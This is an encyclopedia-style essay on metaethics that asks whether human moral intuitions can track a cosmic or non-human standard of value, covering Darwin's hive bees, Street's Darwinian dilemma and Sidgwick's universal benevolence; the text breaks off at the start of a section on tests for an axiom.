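# Parochial and Cosmic Moral Standards: Whether Human Moral Intuitions Can Track a Non-Human Standard of Value

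## What the question asks

Philosophers have long asked whether humans can judge right and wrong by a standard that does not depend on being human. Human moral judgement developed in one social species, whose members raise helpless young, trade favours and live in groups that compete with other groups. A parochial standard depends on the needs, history or psychology of one group or species; calling a standard parochial is not a criticism. A cosmic standpoint claims to judge value without relying on anything peculiar to humans. The subject belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Many of the arguments use thought experiments about other minds, such as those of bees, aliens, gods and the beings that might one day succeed humanity.

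Suppose that a disease is about to kill ten billion non-human creatures on a distant planet, each of which suffers, plans and loves as fully as a human being does. Making a cure requires the slow and painful death of every child in one human city. A judge knows all the ordinary facts (who will suffer, how much, for how long) and gives equal weight to the equal interests of every being in the universe. After adding up the two sides, the judge approves of making the cure, though nearly every human being would find the act monstrous.

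Either the judge is mistaken, or the humans are, or there is nothing here to be mistaken about. A vote among the humans would not settle which. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, argues that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way. More information can settle some moral disputes, such as one in Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* between two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. But the judge and the humans already agree on the facts. They may also agree about what matters and differ over how much it matters. Bedke discusses a similar case on a smaller scale, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Two people can agree that saving five counts in favour of pushing and that killing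 the man counts against it, and still weigh the two differently. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who believed in several basic duties, thought that no self-evident rule fixes such weights.

### Three senses of "cosmic"

The judge takes up a cosmic standpoint, but "cosmic" can refer to three separate claims that are easy to confuse.

An impartial standard counts equal interests equally, whoever has them. Imagine a town whose citizens vote to give every creature's pain the same weight as their own, and who admit that only their vote makes this policy right. Their standard is as impartial as the judge's. It also depends entirely on their attitudes, since they could repeal it next year, and no one wiser than they are helped create it.

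On an attitude-independent standard, what is valuable does not depend on what anyone values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could be wrong about that. Whether it is worth $1000 does depend on people, because it would be worth more if they all thought it was. A moral standard can be attitude-independent and still be grossly partial. The same entry imagines someone who believes that different duties and values apply to different castes and who, when asked why, answers that the universe is objectively like that. If this person also believed that a high-caste person's pain matters more than a low-caste person's, the standard they believed in would be attitude-independent but not at all impartial. It would hold even if every superior mind rejected it.

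If pain is bad in an attitude-independent way, it would still be bad if every onlooker approved of it. Attitude-independent value can still depend on minds in other ways. Pain requires a mind to feel it, and an agent's intentions affect whether an act is wrong.

Finally, a standard may be one that wiser or more powerful beings hold or would agree on. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Nick Bostrom (2024) describes norms that rest on the preferences or agreements of whatever beings dominate at the largest scale. He lists "more powerful civilizations have more votes" among the voting rules such an order might use. Norms set under that rule would not be impartial. They would not be attitude-independent either, since they would change whenever the powerful changed their minds.

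The judge in the story is impartial and knows enough to count as a superior mind of a sort. Neither its impartiality nor its knowledge makes it true, independently of everyone's attitudes, that equal interests count equally. A reader who feels that the verdict has authority over human beings may be adding that assumption to the story.

### Realism and antirealism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and antirealism is its denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a weaker definition, on which a realist need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Philosophers sometimes call this weaker view minimal realism, and call the view that adds independence robust realism. The second sense of "cosmic" concerns robust realism, because if human attitudes made a standard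 true, the standard would depend on human beings even if its content were perfectly impartial.

Antirealists come in three kinds, and they would describe the quarrel with the judge quite differently.

Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer thought that a person who says "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false, and might as well say "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, the humans express horror, the judge expresses approval, and neither says anything false. Error theorists hold that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, which is how atheists see claims about God's love. They think the judge and the humans are both wrong, because no act has the property of being right or monstrous.

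Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think these facts depend on attitudes, as the diamond's price does. If they depend on human attitudes, the judge has got the answer wrong. Some philosophers instead hold that the verdicts of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who knows everything and favours nobody, determine what is right. The judge in the story nearly fits this description and so could hardly be mistaken, because the judge's approval would make the act right. A robust realist cannot accept this. On the realist's view, the judge's knowledge and lack of bias may make the verdict reliable but cannot make it true.

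Realists can argue that anti-realists should have to prove their case because common sense favours realism, since people who argue about slavery take themselves to be trying to get something right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism questions whether ordinary opinion is so definite. Some surveys meant to measure belief in objective morality seem to have measured belief in absolutism, the idea that moral truths do not vary from group to group, and the man with his castes shows that a person can hold one belief without the other. People are also reluctant to defer to experts on moral questions, which would be odd if they thought of moral facts as they think of facts about carbon. And common sense can be wrong. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but it flies straight.

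But noncognitivists also have to explain why moral sentences behave grammatically like factual ones. "Stealing is wrong" can serve as a premise in an argument or follow the word "if", which a cry of disapproval cannot easily do.

### What an intuition is worth

The humans respond to the judge with a moral intuition, that killing the children is monstrous. A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right, wrong, good or bad which a person does not infer from other judgements. Many philosophers now class intuitions as seemings, along with how things look and how one remembers them. Bedke uses the old example of a straight stick that looks bent in water. It still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, so a seeming is different from a belief, and it can mislead.

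According to the philosopher Michael Huemer's principle of Phenomenal Conservatism, if something seems true to you and you believe it on that basis, your belief has some justification until something defeats it. On this principle, the human horror would count against the judge from the start. But the principle also gives the beliefs of a deceiving demon's victim, to whom only false things seem true, as much justification as anyone else's. Philosophers who find this too generous require a justified belief to come from a process that reliably gets things right. On their view, the horror carries no weight unless what horrifies human beings is connected to what is wrong.

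The judge also relies on intuition, because no measurement can show that equal interests count equally. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of "the point of view of the universe", thought it self-evident that one person's good is as important as any other's, which is an appeal to intuition about a general principle. So the dispute is between an intuition about a principle and an intuition about a case. The usual procedure in ethics is to look for principles that explain as many intuitions as possible, give up whichever principles or intuitions fit worst, and repeat this until the rest are coherent. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, and the procedure for reaching it does not settle in advance whether to give up the principle or the intuition about the case.

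Optics explains both why the stick is straight and why it looks bent. Someone who wants to show that the humans are mistaken would want a similar explanation of their horror, one that doesn't assume the act is horrible. The obvious place to look is the history of human moral feeling.

### Causes and justifications

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes an empirical sense of "morality" from a normative one. A biologist who asks how morality evolved wants to explain observable facts, such as that people make moral judgements, feel guilt and resent cheats. Someone who asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers wants to know how to live. Morality in the empirical sense has a history within one species, but it takes further argument to show whether that history discredits any answer to the normative question.

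Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out what the argument would need. He begins with a case where it plainly fails. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if that were true, a critic would still have to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave. Every belief has causes, true beliefs included. On the other hand, a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin has no justification for the result, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off track". A debunking argument therefore has two premises:

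- Causal premise: some process X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.

The person's belief is therefore unjustified. In evolutionary debunking arguments, X is natural selection, but in other debunking arguments it can be upbringing, vanity or self-interest.

The causal premise requires an off-track process to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth also helps explain it. Showing that such a process influenced the belief is not enough, because Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and that is no reason to doubt relativity. The process must also explain why the person still holds the belief, since someone who formed it for bad reasons may later have found good ones.

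Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only about whether the believer is justified. The belief could still be true, just as the coin could land on the right answer. So the fact that a moral judgement came from social life does not by itself show that it is false, and shows that it is unjustified only if neither that origin nor later reflection had any connection with moral truth.

The philosopher William FitzPatrick, in Nautilus' *Are We Cut Out for Universal Morality?*, argues that later reflection often does have such a connection. For example, people who believe it is wrong to deny girls the schooling that boys receive can give reasons: sex is irrelevant to the ability to learn, the interests that education serves are human interests, and thwarting them does serious harm. If these are good reasons, a full explanation of the belief has to mention that people grasped them, and not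 just cite empathy and upbringing. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* draws a parallel with mathematics, where a list of causal influences would poorly explain why a competent person believes a theorem.

A debunker can answer that these reasons only seem good because of the same upbringing and inherited feelings. FitzPatrick replies that people regularly take their evolved abilities far beyond their original uses, for example to eleven-dimensional physics. The comparison with physics is imperfect, because experiments can check a physical theory and nothing so direct can check a moral one. Some realists say that scientific observation also depends on theory, so the difference is smaller than it appears. Others prefer a comparison with mathematics, which does not depend on experiment. Neither reply resolves the problem that careful moral philosophers still disagree about fundamentals.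 Kahane adds that ethical reasoning eventually reaches an intuition that no further reason supports, and that the cause of the intuition matters most at that point. FitzPatrick's case is convincing for beliefs like the one about schooling, but it gives less support to the bare conviction that pain is bad.

A debunking argument can also undermine the views of the person who makes it. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggests that people oppose euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have traced Singer's own utilitarianism to the same source. The judge's rule of equal counting also has a human history, at least for the humans who find it attractive. Kahane also notes that these arguments presuppose objectivism. If human concerns are the source of value, there is no independent truth for them to miss, so it makes no sense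 to object that their origins failed to track it. Anyone who says that social life has misled the humans about the children is therefore assuming that the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Five questions in one

Whether human intuitions can track a non-human standard breaks down into five questions, and an answer to one often leaves the others open.

Whether a non-human standard exists depends on the sense of "non-human". An impartial standard exists as soon as somebody states it, and the dispute is about its authority. An attitude-independent standard exists only if robust realism is true. A standard of superior minds exists only if there are such minds and they agree on something. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum post in reply to Bostrom, objects that his proposal relies on poorly grounded assumptions about how aliens and advanced artificial minds would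 think and what they would want.

A non-human standard of value need not differ from the human one. FitzPatrick's candidates for objective wrongs include slavery, rape and cruelty to animals, and most people today would agree that these are wrong without appealing to a non-human standard. Even under a strictly impartial standard, parents might still be right to look after their own children first, if children do best that way.

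Moral realism does not guarantee that human beings could know a non-human standard of value. If moral facts do not depend on what people think, everybody could be wrong about them, so the wish for objective morality is hard to reconcile with the wish for certain access to it. Bostrom asks why a species with an "idiosyncratic evolutionary trajectory and troubled history" should be better at finding moral truth than the other minds in the cosmos. He concedes that, without direct communication, human beings might have only their own moral thinking to help them guess what those minds believe.

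Would a non-human standard of value give human beings reasons to act? David Hume argued that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism applies the point to power. A powerful being's command doesn't imply anything about what anyone should do unless one also assumes that people owe that being obedience. Bostrom tries to support an assumption of this kind with ordinary cases. A traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open has some moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. That is plausible, but it is much less clear that the same kind of courtesy could require people to give up a city's children.

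If human intuitions carry any weight, the fact that the standard seems evil is some evidence against it. How much depends on how much more likely people would be to feel this horror if the standard were wrong than if it were correct. If they would be equally likely to feel it either way, the horror is no evidence at all. Attachment to one's own kind might well produce horror at the death of the city's children even if the judge were right. It would not explain horror at a standard that recommended torturing strangers on a distant planet for no purpose, so that horror would be considerably stronger evidence.

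## Darwin's hive bees and the evolution of moral judgement

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin (1871) thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed roughly as far as that of humans. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its group, feel some sympathy for the other members and help them. An animal with a good memory will also look back on what it has done. Hunger is strong for a while and hard to recall once it has passed, whereas the desire for company is constant. So an animal that snatched food from a companion will feel discomfort when it remembers the act, because it is no longer hungry but still wants company. Darwin traced the feeling of "ought" to this discomfort. Language then allows the group to make its wishes known, and habit strengthens each member's obedience to them.

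This explains why an animal would have a conscience, but not what that conscience would approve of. Darwin compared conscience to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things. He then imagined people raised in exactly the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them. On Darwin's account these people would have real consciences, so a woman who spared her brother on a passing impulse would later feel that she ought to have killed him.

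In a real hive, male bees, or drones, do not forage, and after the mating season they eat honey that the colony needs for the winter, so the workers drive them out or kill them. Darwin thought the bees' hatred of their nearest relations had developed because it served the community.

Darwin was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently but denied in 1869 that it could account for the noblest parts of human morality. Hale explains in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Darwin responded by appealing to selection among groups and to the instincts that bind parents and children. This made human kindness a natural product of evolution. It also meant that fratricide could be a duty, because what helps a group survive depends on how the group lives.

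### Cobbe's Martians and Sidgwick's superior bee

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher who campaigned for women's suffrage and against experiments on live animals, believed that the moral law requires a divine lawgiver. She attacked Darwin's book in her essay "Darwinism in Morals". Darwin's footnote dates the essay to April 1872, but *The Spectator* carried a notice of it on 15 April 1871. According to Alison Stone's introduction to *Frances Power Cobbe*, a collection of Cobbe's writings, the essay led Cobbe and Darwin to fall out.

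Darwin's hive bees alarmed Cobbe, though she did not object to natural explanations as such. Her essay begins by complaining that whenever people find out how something is done, they conclude that God did not do it. Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* quotes her objection that Darwin had reduced the moral sense to a "provincial prejudice" of one small world, at which "better-informed people now residing on Mars" would smile. But if Darwin was right, the Martians' moral sense would have an evolutionary history too. Knowing more about planets or chemistry would not make their moral judgement any less provincial. Their amusement would count against human morality only if they had found some moral truth that does not depend on either planet, and nothing in Darwin's account guarantees that they would.

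In a review of Cobbe's collected essays in the *Academy* on 15 June 1872, Henry Sidgwick suggested that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin quoted the remark in his second edition but doubted it. Many human societies, which he called savage, had controlled their numbers by killing infant girls, among other means, so high intelligence did not guarantee mild methods. He replied to Cobbe that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of their community, and that he hoped few people's belief in virtue had so weak a foundation.

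Sidgwick's rejoinder depends on what makes the bee superior. A bee who merely knows more might work out how to raise only as many drones as the honey can feed, but she would prefer this to killing the surplus only if she already minded killing them. If she instead has more sympathy, Sidgwick has given her a human virtue, and it is no surprise that she agrees with humans. He needs a bee who sees by reason alone that her brother's life matters. He believed that reason could show such things, but in his remark about the superior bee he assumes this without arguing for it.

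Darwin's reply to Cobbe also has a gap. He took the general good as his standard of morality, meaning the greatest possible number of individuals in full health and vigour. By that standard the bees may be right to kill their brothers and humans right to spare theirs, since one principle can call for different acts in different conditions. But Lillehammer points out that Darwin would then have to approve of female infanticide wherever it had benefited a community, and he probably didn't. Richard Joyce, a present-day philosopher who sides with Cobbe, finds it unclear why the moral sense should have become reliable in the particular culture of the British Empire.

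Darwin's example is also ambiguous. "Reared" suggests ordinary human beings, with human feelings, who live in a hive. If their community would starve unless somebody died, a change in their duties might be justified. But Darwin could also mean creatures who inherit the feelings of bees. Their judgements would differ from ours even in identical circumstances. This version is more troubling for anyone who thinks moral truth doesn't vary with the judge.

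The resulting worry, which Lillehammer calls the contingency challenge, is that humans would have held different moral beliefs had they evolved differently, even if the moral facts had stayed the same. In *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876), Sidgwick held that evolution has "little or no bearing upon ethics". He argued that every human faculty has a long history of development, so anyone who distrusts the moral faculty for that reason must also distrust the faculties that led to the theory of evolution. This answers critics who object only that the moral faculty has a history, but not the contingency challenge, which concerns how easily that history could have led to opposite beliefs. Sidgwick partly conceded the point in a later paper, writing that a critic would have to show that a belief's origins were "more likely to produce a false belief than a true one".

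### Kin selection and reciprocal altruism

Darwin did not know about genes, and twentieth-century biologists could say more precisely how selection might favour an animal that helps others at its own expense. One mechanism is kin selection. An animal's relatives carry copies of many of its genes, so a gene that makes the animal help them can spread even if the helper itself leaves fewer young. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as an inequality:

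r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene from a shared ancestor. Suppose an act leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the relative with three more. For a full brother or sister, r is 0.5 in humans, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, and selection favours helping. For a first cousin, r is 0.125, so rb is only 0.375, and selection favours keeping the food.

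Relatedness is different in bees because drones hatch from unfertilised eggs. If one male has fathered the whole colony, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters but only 0.25 to her brothers. Selection would favour the same act if she did it for a sister (2.25) but not for a brother (0.75). Honeybee queens mate with many males, which greatly lowers the average relatedness among workers, so relatedness alone does not explain why workers kill drones. But the example shows how a detail of reproduction that seems morally unimportant can change which relatives an animal is inclined to help.

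The other mechanism, reciprocal altruism, works between unrelated animals. One helps another now and gets help back later. If the giver loses one unit of benefit by sharing a meal and gains three when a meal is returned, it gains on average as long as the chance of a return is greater than one in three. The animals have to meet repeatedly, and they do better if they can recognise cheats and refuse to help them. Members of a group can also contribute to a common pool and draw on it when in need.

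"Altruism" here is a technical term defined by effects on reproduction, so a worker bee counts as an altruist even if she feels nothing. Explaining a sense of duty takes a further step. Michael Ruse and Edward O. Wilson (1986) suggest in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* that people cooperate better when they believe in an objective morality that binds everyone. People who stopped to calculate the return on each favour would be slower and less trustworthy partners than people who felt they ought to help.

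### An idiosyncratic genetic history

Ruse, a philosopher, and Wilson, a biologist who studied ants, hold that "epigenetic rules" shape moral thinking. These rules are inherited biases in how the mind develops that make a person more likely to adopt some beliefs and habits than others, without forcing any of them.

Their clearest evidence comes from colour. Wavelength changes continuously across the spectrum, yet people see four broad bands of blue, green, yellow and red. When native speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart, the words fell into clusters that matched those bands. An experimenter then taught invented colour words to volunteers among the Dani people of New Guinea, whose language had very few. Volunteers given words centred on the four bands learned them about twice as fast as those given words that fell between the bands.

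The moral example is incest between brothers and sisters. Such matings produce more children with serious inherited disorders, and most people find the idea repugnant. The feeling is a response to growing up together rather than to knowledge of the harm. Children who live closely together before the age of about six seldom form strong sexual bonds with each other later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim and in Chinese households that brought up a son's future wife alongside him. In ancestral conditions, a shared childhood was a good sign of shared parents. Many societies have turned this feeling into a moral rule, although its cue can be present when there is no genetic risk.

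Ruse and Wilson admit that one taboo is far from the whole of morality, but they conclude that moral premises come from an "idiosyncratic genetic history" and hold only for the species with that history. They also deny that any single set of premises would best help every civilised species survive, whatever its form or home planet. In their view, human cultures tend to converge on similar rules because humans share most of their inherited biases, but another intelligent species need not converge on them.

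In "Moral Philosophy as Applied Science" (1986), Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson imagine an intelligent alien species whose members sincerely regard cannibalism, incest, killing their parents, loving darkness and decay, and eating one another's faeces as highly moral. They suggest that humans might feel the same if our ancestors had been something other than meat-eating apes of the savanna.

Some items on this list are less foreign than they sound. If the aliens' young could digest food only with microbes from an adult's gut, feeding them faeces might be an act of care, much like breastfeeding. A human doctor on that planet could recommend it without giving up any moral principle. Killing parents is a better example of a foreign morality, provided the parents are healthy and want to live. Even then, the aliens differ from us in their basic premises only if they would still approve of the killing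 after learning everything we know about what it is like for the parents.

Ruse and Wilson then argue that there is no objective morality for either species to discover. They reason that evolution explains why people think about right and wrong as they do, and that people would think the same way even if no moral facts existed outside them, so such facts would be redundant. Their evidence does not justify this conclusion, because a belief can lose its justification and still be true, as Kahane's coin toss showed. Their aside that perhaps cannibalism is obligatory if external premises do exist supports the view that we do not know the moral truth better than it supports the view that there is none.

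### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street (2006) argues more carefully in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She asks how realists can explain the relation between the evolutionary causes of human values and the evaluative truths they believe in. Her target is robust realism about all reasons and values, not only moral ones. This realism holds that evaluative truths are independent even of the attitudes people would have after full reflection. She presents the evolutionary story as speculation and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

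Street's first premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. A creature that saw danger to its own life as a reason to do something would walk off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its young. Neither would leave many descendants. People in many cultures think that survival is worth pursuing, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, that people should return favors, and that those who deliberately harm others should be avoided or punished. Street says her premise would be in trouble if most people held opposite views, such as that anyone who helps you deserves to be hurt. Further support comes from chimpanzees, which seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

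Evolution influences moral judgement indirectly. Human ancestors could inherit a wordless pull towards some responses, like the one a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, but not the explicit principle that "one ought to help those who help you". The ability to put such a pull into words and question it came much later, and people sometimes decide to resist the pull. Street claims that if the pulls had been very different, people's considered judgements would have been very different too.

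Street gives three examples. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they had to kill another man's children, and the mothers might hold no lasting grudge. If humans had evolved like bonobos, sex with many partners might seem called for in all sorts of situations. If they had evolved like social insects, they might be devoted to the whole community and care about their own survival only as far as it helped others. The insect case is close to Darwin's but removes his ambiguity, because Street changes what people inherit and not merely how they grow up.

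Realists must either deny or accept that the evolutionary influences are related to evaluative truth, and Street argues that both choices create problems for realism.

If realists deny any link between natural selection and evaluative truth, then trusting evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat, which could get there only by luck. There are a vast number of possible evaluative judgements, and selection would have favoured some over others for reasons unrelated to truth. Most human values would then probably be mistaken, a conclusion few realists want to accept.

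A realist may answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But a person who reflects on one value always relies on others, and if selection distorted all of them, the values used to make the correction are distorted too. This reply is persuasive, though reflection also draws on logic and ordinary facts, which Street's argument does not call into question. A person can use these to discover that he treats strangers worse than neighbours for no reason he can name, but he cannot work out from these alone whether to treat the strangers better or the neighbours worse.

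If realists instead accept a relation between evolution and evaluative truth, the obvious one is what Street calls the tracking account, on which people who could recognise evaluative truths survived and reproduced better than people who couldn't. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something like this when he wrote that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street's rival explanation is the adaptive link account, on which judgements about reasons connect a situation with a useful response, much as a hot surface makes a hand pull back or an insect's visit makes a Venus flytrap close. A person who receives help, for example, feels that it calls for help in return, and so gives it. The feeling was useful because of the behaviour it led to, whether or not it was true.

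Both accounts are scientific hypotheses about the same facts, and Street thinks the adaptive link account is better in three ways. Two of these are that it is simpler, because it does not need independent evaluative truths, and that it is clearer, because a realist has to explain why noticing such truths would have helped. An animal benefits from noticing a fire or a predator because either can injure or kill it. But most animals gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency radio waves, and a truth outside the natural world can't harm an animal the way a fire or a predator can.

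The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The adaptive link account easily explains this, because favouring insiders directed help to relatives and to those likely to return it. The tracking account would have to explain it by the claim that outsiders really do matter less, which many people now reject. The tracking account also explains little about the judgements that humans never make, such as that the colour purple is a reason to scream. These judgements may be false, but that does not explain why nobody finds them tempting.

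Realists who identify goodness with a natural property can answer the second of these points more easily. If being good just is, say, promoting health and cooperation, then our ancestors could well have benefited from noticing what was good. Street replies that these realists must hold that goodness would have been the same natural property even if humans had cared about something else entirely. They must therefore still explain why the property that evolved creatures happened to care about should be the right one.

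Antirealists who think that human attitudes make evaluative claims true have no such coincidence to explain. But they must accept that a species with the attitudes of bees would have different evaluative truths, and that humans could not say that species had missed anything.

### What the argument does to a belief

A small calculation shows the difference between a belief that tracks the truth and one that doesn't. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Take the claim that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and suppose that somebody who has not yet learned what humans believe gives it a probability of 0.3. They then learn that nearly all humans believe it. If the adaptive link account is right, humans would probably have come to believe the claim whether it was true or false, so let the probability of the belief be 0.9 in both cases. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability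 of the claim:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.3

The human belief has made no difference. Now suppose that selection did track the truth, so that humans would have had only a 0.3 chance of believing the claim if it were false:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

This time the belief is evidence, and it takes the claim from unlikely to slightly more likely than not.

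In the first case the probability stays at 0.3. To lower it, a critic would have to show that humans were more likely to hold the belief if it was false than if it was true, which is what Sidgwick had asked for.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Street's conclusion that most human values are probably wrong relies on there being so many possible values that each starts with a very low probability. If twenty rival principles start with equal probability, each gets 0.05. A realist who finds the claim about parents obvious may want to start it at 0.95. Equal likelihoods leave either figure unchanged. But selection also explains why the claim seems obvious, so using that obviousness to set the starting probability counts the same intuition twice.

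The phrase "if it were false" raises a problem, because many realists think that basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, could not have been false. On that view, the probabilities make sense only as a measure of the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which claims are true. The hive still matters to such a person, because it shows that the same kind of process could have produced confident belief in the opposite claim.

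### Good survival and third factors

Street claims that a realist who accepts a relation between selection and truth must accept the tracking account. David Enoch (2010) disagrees in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism*, because two things can be correlated without either affecting the other. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both.

Enoch's third factor is that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led human ancestors to value the things that helped them to survive. If survival is good, those things are usually good to some extent, so our ancestors' values were roughly right even though selection was never sensitive to value. Later reflection can then improve on those values. Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, offers a similar account with pleasure and pain in place of survival. Selection made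 creatures enjoy what helped them to reproduce, and also made them think such things good. If pleasure is usually good, many of those judgements are correct. If it isn't, Skarsaune accepts that the sceptic is right.

These accounts show that Street's two options are not the only ones. Critics usually object that the accounts assume what they need to prove, since selection would produce the belief that survival is good whether or not it were true. Defenders answer that nobody can show that human eyesight is reliable without at some point using their eyes, and that it would be unfair to demand more of ethics than of perception. That is a fair answer to a critic who doubts everything at once.

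Enoch's third-factor account works less well against the bees, because a philosopher in the hive could give the same argument. The survival of the hive is good, she would say, and killing our brothers helps the hive survive, so our sense of duty is roughly right. Enoch might agree with her if the colony would otherwise starve. But suppose the hive could spare the drones with little loss to itself, and she still thinks their lives count for nothing against that loss. Humans would disagree, and each side could defend its values from its own view of what is good. A third-factor account explains how a species with a correct starting point could go on to form reliable values, but it cannot establish which species has that starting point.

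### Arithmetic in the hive

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued against conclusions like Wilson's by comparing morality with mathematics. Human beings also owe their ability to count to evolution, but nobody infers from this that there are no arithmetical truths. So the evolution of a capacity for moral judgement cannot by itself show that there are no moral truths. Sidgwick had made much the same point when he wrote that the history of moral intuitions matters no more to ethics than the history of spatial perception does to geometry.

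This refutes the simplest version of the redundancy argument, but the two cases differ. Suppose two lions go into a cave and one comes out. An ancestor who concluded that the cave was empty would have been in danger, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning that two minus one is one. Street explains why caring for children was advantageous without mentioning any truth about what parents ought to do. Lillehammer adds that basic arithmetic would probably stay the same across more of the ways humans might have evolved than moral judgement would, because almost any creature needs arithmetic to get around in the world.

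He also considers the Sidgwickian reply that if humans had evolved like bees, they might have grasped neither moral nor mathematical truths, but that this would be their misfortune and no reason for us to doubt what we do grasp. But a species that never learns arithmetic has no rival arithmetic, whereas the people in Darwin's hive have a rival morality and are as sure of it as humans are of theirs. Geometry is also an awkward model for moral knowledge, because Euclid's axiom about parallel lines seemed self-evident for two thousand years and physical space turned out not to obey it.

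Some philosophers would apply the reply only to universal benevolence, which has no obvious reproductive benefit. For other moral beliefs, the comparison with mathematics shows that evolved creatures could know moral truths but does not explain how they came to know them.

### Is a wholly alien morality conceivable?

Robert Richards, a historian of science who defended an evolutionary ethics in the 1980s, held that a fundamentally different alien morality is inconceivable. In his view, to act morally means to act for the good of the community out of concern for others. Alien rules that served no such purpose would not be a morality, even if the aliens obeyed them earnestly.

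The theory of selection gives him some support. Kin selection needs only inheritance and relatives, and reciprocal altruism needs only repeated interactions and a way to deal with cheats. None of these conditions is special to Earth, so intelligent social creatures elsewhere would quite likely favour kin to some degree and have some sense of fair return. Ruse and Wilson pass over this too quickly when they stress how idiosyncratic human history has been.

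Darwin's hive passes Richards's test because a woman who kills her brother when the community needs his share of the food is acting for the good of the community. So are Ruse and Wilson's aliens, if killing the old keeps the young alive. Richards can say that these species share a basic morality with us, but that morality is too general to forbid the acts that made them seem alien, and it does not specify who belongs to the community or what its good consists of. Even if every species in the universe converged on more specific rules, similar selection pressures could explain the convergence even if the rules were not true.

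### Concern that outgrew the group

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) question how much of human morality natural selection explains. If morality developed to help groups compete, we would expect people to care mainly about their own group. Yet many people now accept that foreigners have human rights, and that cruelty to animals is wrong even when the animals can do nothing in return. Buchanan and Powell argue that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response, which develops strongly where people encounter signs of danger such as infectious disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. Where people are safer and better off, their concern can extend much further.

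Darwin expected human sympathy to extend one day to all sentient creatures, which is a useful correction to the idea that human nature fixes a narrow limit on moral concern. Street's appeal to evolutionary influence is also weaker, at least for the widest kinds of concern, since kin selection and reciprocity do not predict that people will care about the suffering of lobsters.

Street, however, allows that culture and reflection also shaped our moral judgments, and asks why they would be any better than selection at finding independent truths. Buchanan and Powell give reasons to think that selection did not directly produce inclusive morality, but they do not show that people came to accept it because it was true. Prosperity may simply have let people extend an old sympathy more widely. Calling this change progress assumes that wider concern is better. Most readers will think it is, and they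 may be right, but they grew up in the societies that changed, which may have shaped their judgment.

This flexibility toward strangers may be specific to one kind of animal. Human ancestors sometimes gained by trading with strangers and sometimes by fighting them, so being able to do either could have been useful. Creatures descended from social insects might have had little to gain from strangers under any conditions. Such a species could become rich and safe, and reason carefully for centuries, without ever caring about anyone outside the hive.

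## Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

Henry Sidgwick (1907) argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that reason alone can show a person that anyone else's good matters as much as their own, a principle philosophers now call universal benevolence. The book first appeared in 1874, three years after *The Descent of Man*, and the 1907 text is its seventh edition. In Sidgwick's opinion, a species that reasoned carefully for centuries and never cared about outsiders would have missed something as plain as an axiom of arithmetic. If he was right, at least one moral belief does not depend on being human.

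### Four tests for an axiom

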